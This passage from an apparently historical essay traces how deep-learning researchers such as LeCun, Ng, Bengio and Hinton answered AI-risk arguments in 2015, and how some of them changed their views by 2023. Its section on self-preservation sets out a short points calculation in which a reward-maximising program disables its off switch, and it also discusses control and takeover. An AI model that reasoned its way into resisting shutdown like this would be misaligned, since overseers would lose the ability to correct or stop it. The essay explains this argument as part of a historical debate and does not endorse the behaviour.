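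The asteroid comparison leaves out Ng's better point, that he didn't know what useful work anyone could do. Astronomers know what an asteroid is and roughly how to deflect one, but in 2015 nobody knew what a superintelligent machine would look like inside. Russell's answer was the twelve-page list of research priorities that came with the January open letter. Its usefulness depended on how much the first dangerous systems would resemble the ones researchers could already study.

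In a widely read blog post, *AI Researchers On AI Risk*, Alexander (2015) argued that the two sides hardly disagreed about when human-level AI would arrive. Bostrom expected it later than the average researcher in his survey did. Alexander argued that they really disagreed about when to start preparing, and he thought the answer depended mostly on whether AI might improve so suddenly that nobody would have time to react.

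In Popular Science's *An Open Letter To Everyone Tricked Into Fearing Artificial Intelligence* (2015), Bart Selman of Cornell, who had co-chaired the 2009 panel, gave a reason to doubt a sudden leap. He said that many problems grow exponentially, so enormous resources bring only modest gains. For example, a plan made of n yes-or-no decisions has 2ⁿ possible versions. If one computer can check every version of a 40-decision plan, a computer a thousand times faster can manage only 50 decisions in the same time, because 2¹⁰ is about a thousand.

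This objection is strong against a program that searches through every possibility, but weaker against one that learns which possibilities to ignore, as people do. Bostrom's equation leaves open which of these cases designing better AI is more like. Neither AlexNet nor DQN designed anything, so they provided no evidence on this question.

### Did the critics attack the wrong argument?

Ng talked about software turning "evil" and said most people he spoke to didn't think the field was on a path to sentience. LeCun told the December symposium that people do bad things to each other because of basic instincts that machines won't have, and that he could think of no reason to build a self-preservation instinct into a machine.

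Russell thought that such replies missed the point. In a passage that FHI reprinted, he wrote that the main concern was a very capable machine with the wrong objective, "not spooky emergent consciousness". Dafoe and Russell (2016) made the same case in *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*, part of a public exchange with Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI. Russell was right about what the argument was, since Bostrom's example of a paperclip-making machine does not depend on the machine being malicious.

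LeCun's remark about self-preservation is more interesting, because it is about goals. The usual reply is that nobody has to build the instinct in. Suppose a program will earn 10 more points if it keeps running, there is a 50 per cent chance that someone will switch it off before it earns any of them, and disabling the switch costs 1 point:

leave the switch alone: 0.5 × 10 = 5

disable it: 10 − 1 = 9

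A program that only maximises points will disable its off switch if it can do so and can predict the consequences. DQN could neither disable a switch nor predict what would follow. The research priorities document called avoiding shutdown a "natural subgoal" and cited an attempt to design a machine that would reliably let people turn it off. None of the proposed designs met all the requirements.

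LeCun made his case better in his 2016 post, where he wrote that a takeover would require "many stupid engineering mistakes", like building a car with a 1,000-horsepower engine and no brakes. Muehlhauser, who had run MIRI, replied that nobody he knew feared malevolent AI and that the harm would be a side effect of other goals. This is a fair correction, but it doesn't answer the car comparison. LeCun assumed that engineers would fit good brakes, but the failed attempt to design an off switch suggests that they might not know how to do so for a very capable machine.

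### Fear of hype

Several of these researchers worried instead about the publicity. AI had gone through "winters", periods when funding collapsed after researchers failed to deliver what they had promised. LeCun wrote in 2013 that "Hype killed AI four times in the last five decades." In the 2015 interview excerpted in *Brains, real and metaphorical*, he even objected to descriptions of deep learning as working like the brain, because they made it sound magical.

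In Popular Science's *Why Artificial Intelligence Will Not Obliterate Humanity*, Bengio said that people in his field worried about "fear-mongering". It could put off students and investors, and he thought someone who believed the warnings might physically attack researchers. Dileep George had co-founded Vicarious, one of the two AI companies that Musk had been watching. He told the magazine that the field was a long way from anything that should concern the public.

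LeCun, Ng and George all had jobs that depended on AI's reputation, which gave them a reason to play down the danger but doesn't make them wrong. In the comments under his post, Alexander objected to people who dismissed worried researchers as biased and worried outsiders as ignorant, because doing both leaves nobody to listen to. The same objection applies to dismissing every sceptic who works for a company.

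Alexander also complained that journalists kept quoting the same few sceptics. He listed prominent researchers who took the danger seriously, including Jürgen Schmidhuber, whose laboratory had won image-recognition contests before AlexNet, and Richard Sutton, who co-wrote the standard textbook on reinforcement learning. Sutton had said that future AIs "will not be under our control". Nobody had polled deep-learning researchers, so the claim that most were unconcerned depends on the impressions of people like Krueger and of Conn, who wrote for the Future of Life Institute and thought that few AI researchers were worried at the start of 2015.

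### What the sceptics signed

Russell and colleagues printed the January 2015 open letter with a list of early signatories that includes LeCun, Bengio, Hinton, George, Etzioni and Poggio. The signatories endorsed the statement that research on making AI "robust and beneficial" is important and timely, but did not say that superintelligence was likely, near or dangerous.

Selman told Popular Science that the letter, which he had helped write, was meant partly to calm the press. He said superintelligence was "not that big of a worry for us" and a suitable project for a few people. Viktoriya Krakovna, one of the institute's founders, was alarmed that reporters had written about almost nothing else. A few days later Musk announced his $10 million gift, and the magazine added a note admitting that it had underplayed the institute's interest in superintelligence.

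This was almost certainly the article that Bengio sent to his laboratory with the radio interview, because Krueger's reply quotes the note at the end. Krueger remembers it as a criticism of the letter, but it is mainly an attack on journalists, so Bengio could sign the letter and circulate the article without contradicting himself.

On practical questions, the sceptics agreed with Russell more than the headlines suggested. LeCun said that even if an AI uprising was very unlikely and very distant, people should think about it and design precautions, as biologists had done before genetic engineering was common. Ng told the symposium he was glad that others were studying the ethics of AI, though he didn't want to spend his own time on it and thought unemployment was the bigger problem. On 29 January 2016, two days after DeepMind announced AlphaGo's win, Bengio told Knight, an editor at MIT Technology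 Review, that some people were "grossly overestimating" the progress. Asked whether it was still important to think about the eventual consequences, he answered "Absolutely" (quoted in *Yoshua Bengio on AI progress, hype and risks*).

### Hinton at the Royal Society

Hinton was unusual in accepting much of the argument for AI risk and continuing his research anyway. At the Royal Society meeting in 2015, Bostrom complained that people tend to think controlling AI will be either hopeless or easy, and that both views give them an excuse to do nothing. Hinton told Bostrom afterwards that he was "in the camp that is hopeless", and that he expected AI "no sooner than 2070".

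Bostrom asked Hinton why he thought AI would not be a force for good, and Hinton said that political systems would use it to terrorise people. When Bostrom asked why he was doing the research, Hinton said he could give the usual arguments, but the truth was that "the prospect of discovery is too sweet". The New Yorker compared this remark to Robert Oppenheimer's description of the atomic bomb as "technically sweet". Asked whether people could control an AI, Hinton compared them to a child trying to control its parents. He said babies manage it because evolution has wired mothers to respond, but he knew of few other cases in which the less intelligent party was in charge.

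Geoffrey Hinton, AlexNet's senior author, was calm mainly because he thought controlling AI would not become a problem until the second half of the century. AlexNet had not reassured him that AI could be controlled.

### DeepMind, the exception

Shane Legg had reached his conclusions about AI risk before DeepMind existed. He ended his 2008 doctoral dissertation, *Machine Superintelligence*, by saying that a superintelligent machine would come close to absolute power, and that careful preparation might avert disaster. In a later interview, which Alexander also quotes, Legg said he expected human-level AI in the mid-2020s and that the risks would become practically important after that. At the December 2015 symposium he called AI safety "both overblown and underemphasized", and argued that it was better to prepare early than to wait until answers were needed.

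Hassabis said that he and his co-founders had long felt that people must use AI responsibly. When Google bought DeepMind in early 2014, the founders insisted on two unusual conditions. Google could never use the company's work for espionage or defence, and an ethics board would oversee the research as it got closer to general AI. Anders Sandberg, a colleague of Bostrom's, told The New Yorker that his institute was happy that DeepMind was among those most likely to succeed, because its founders recognised that there were problems.

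The board did not work out as Hassabis had hoped. He wanted the best researchers to build advanced AI together, in something like a Manhattan Project, so that nobody would have to race. Musk hosted a board meeting at SpaceX in August 2015, where he and Reid Hoffman, the co-founder of LinkedIn, listened to DeepMind's plans. Four months later both were backing OpenAI, a direct competitor.

In *The Infinity Machine*, Mallaby (2026) presents this as a double-cross. He interviewed Hassabis for more than thirty hours, so the book probably reflects how Hassabis felt, although Mallaby also spoke to rivals and to Mustafa Suleyman, the co-founder who had pushed hardest for oversight and later fell out with Hassabis. Musk distrusted Google's control of DeepMind, so he could have seen a rival laboratory as the safer course. Either way, the board was a poor way to prevent a race because its members could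 start a competing laboratory.

### Who changed their minds

Hinton left Google in the spring of 2023 to speak freely about the dangers of AI. Digital Trends' *AI pioneer says fears of existential threat are overblown* reports that when CBS asked him about the chance of AI wiping out humanity, he said it was "not inconceivable". The results he named that year came from large language models, especially OpenAI's GPT-4 and Google's PaLM, which could explain why a joke was funny. His opinion about control had hardly changed since 2015, but he no longer thought that machines cleverer than people were 30 to 50 years away.

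By January 2024 Hinton seemed certain that things would soon go badly wrong. In *Are We Doomed?*, Galchen (2024) recounts hearing Hinton, then 76, tell a class at the University of Chicago that he had timed his life perfectly and would die before the end. In 2026 the publisher of Mallaby's book described him as one of the academic pioneers "who now fear for human survival".

Bengio changed his mind for a similar reason. In March 2023 he signed an open letter that asked laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for six months. According to Matuschak, in *Many eminent AI scientists fear (various kinds of) AI risk*, Bengio cited an "unexpected acceleration" and said he probably would not have signed a year earlier. That May he and Hinton signed a one-sentence statement comparing the risk of extinction from AI to pandemics and nuclear war. Krueger, a former student of Bengio's,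 had proposed the idea. Bengio has since become one of the best-known campaigners for research on AI safety.

LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio for their work on deep learning, saw the same language models and did not change his mind. In June 2023 he told the BBC that AI would not take over the world and that the fear was "a projection of human nature on machines", the argument he had made in 2015. He called existential fears "preposterous", according to TIME's *Yann LeCun*. His case had never rested only on how far away human-level AI was, so better language models gave him little reason to reconsider. *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026) still addresses how machines could learn abstract models of the world, an ability he thinks language models largely lack.
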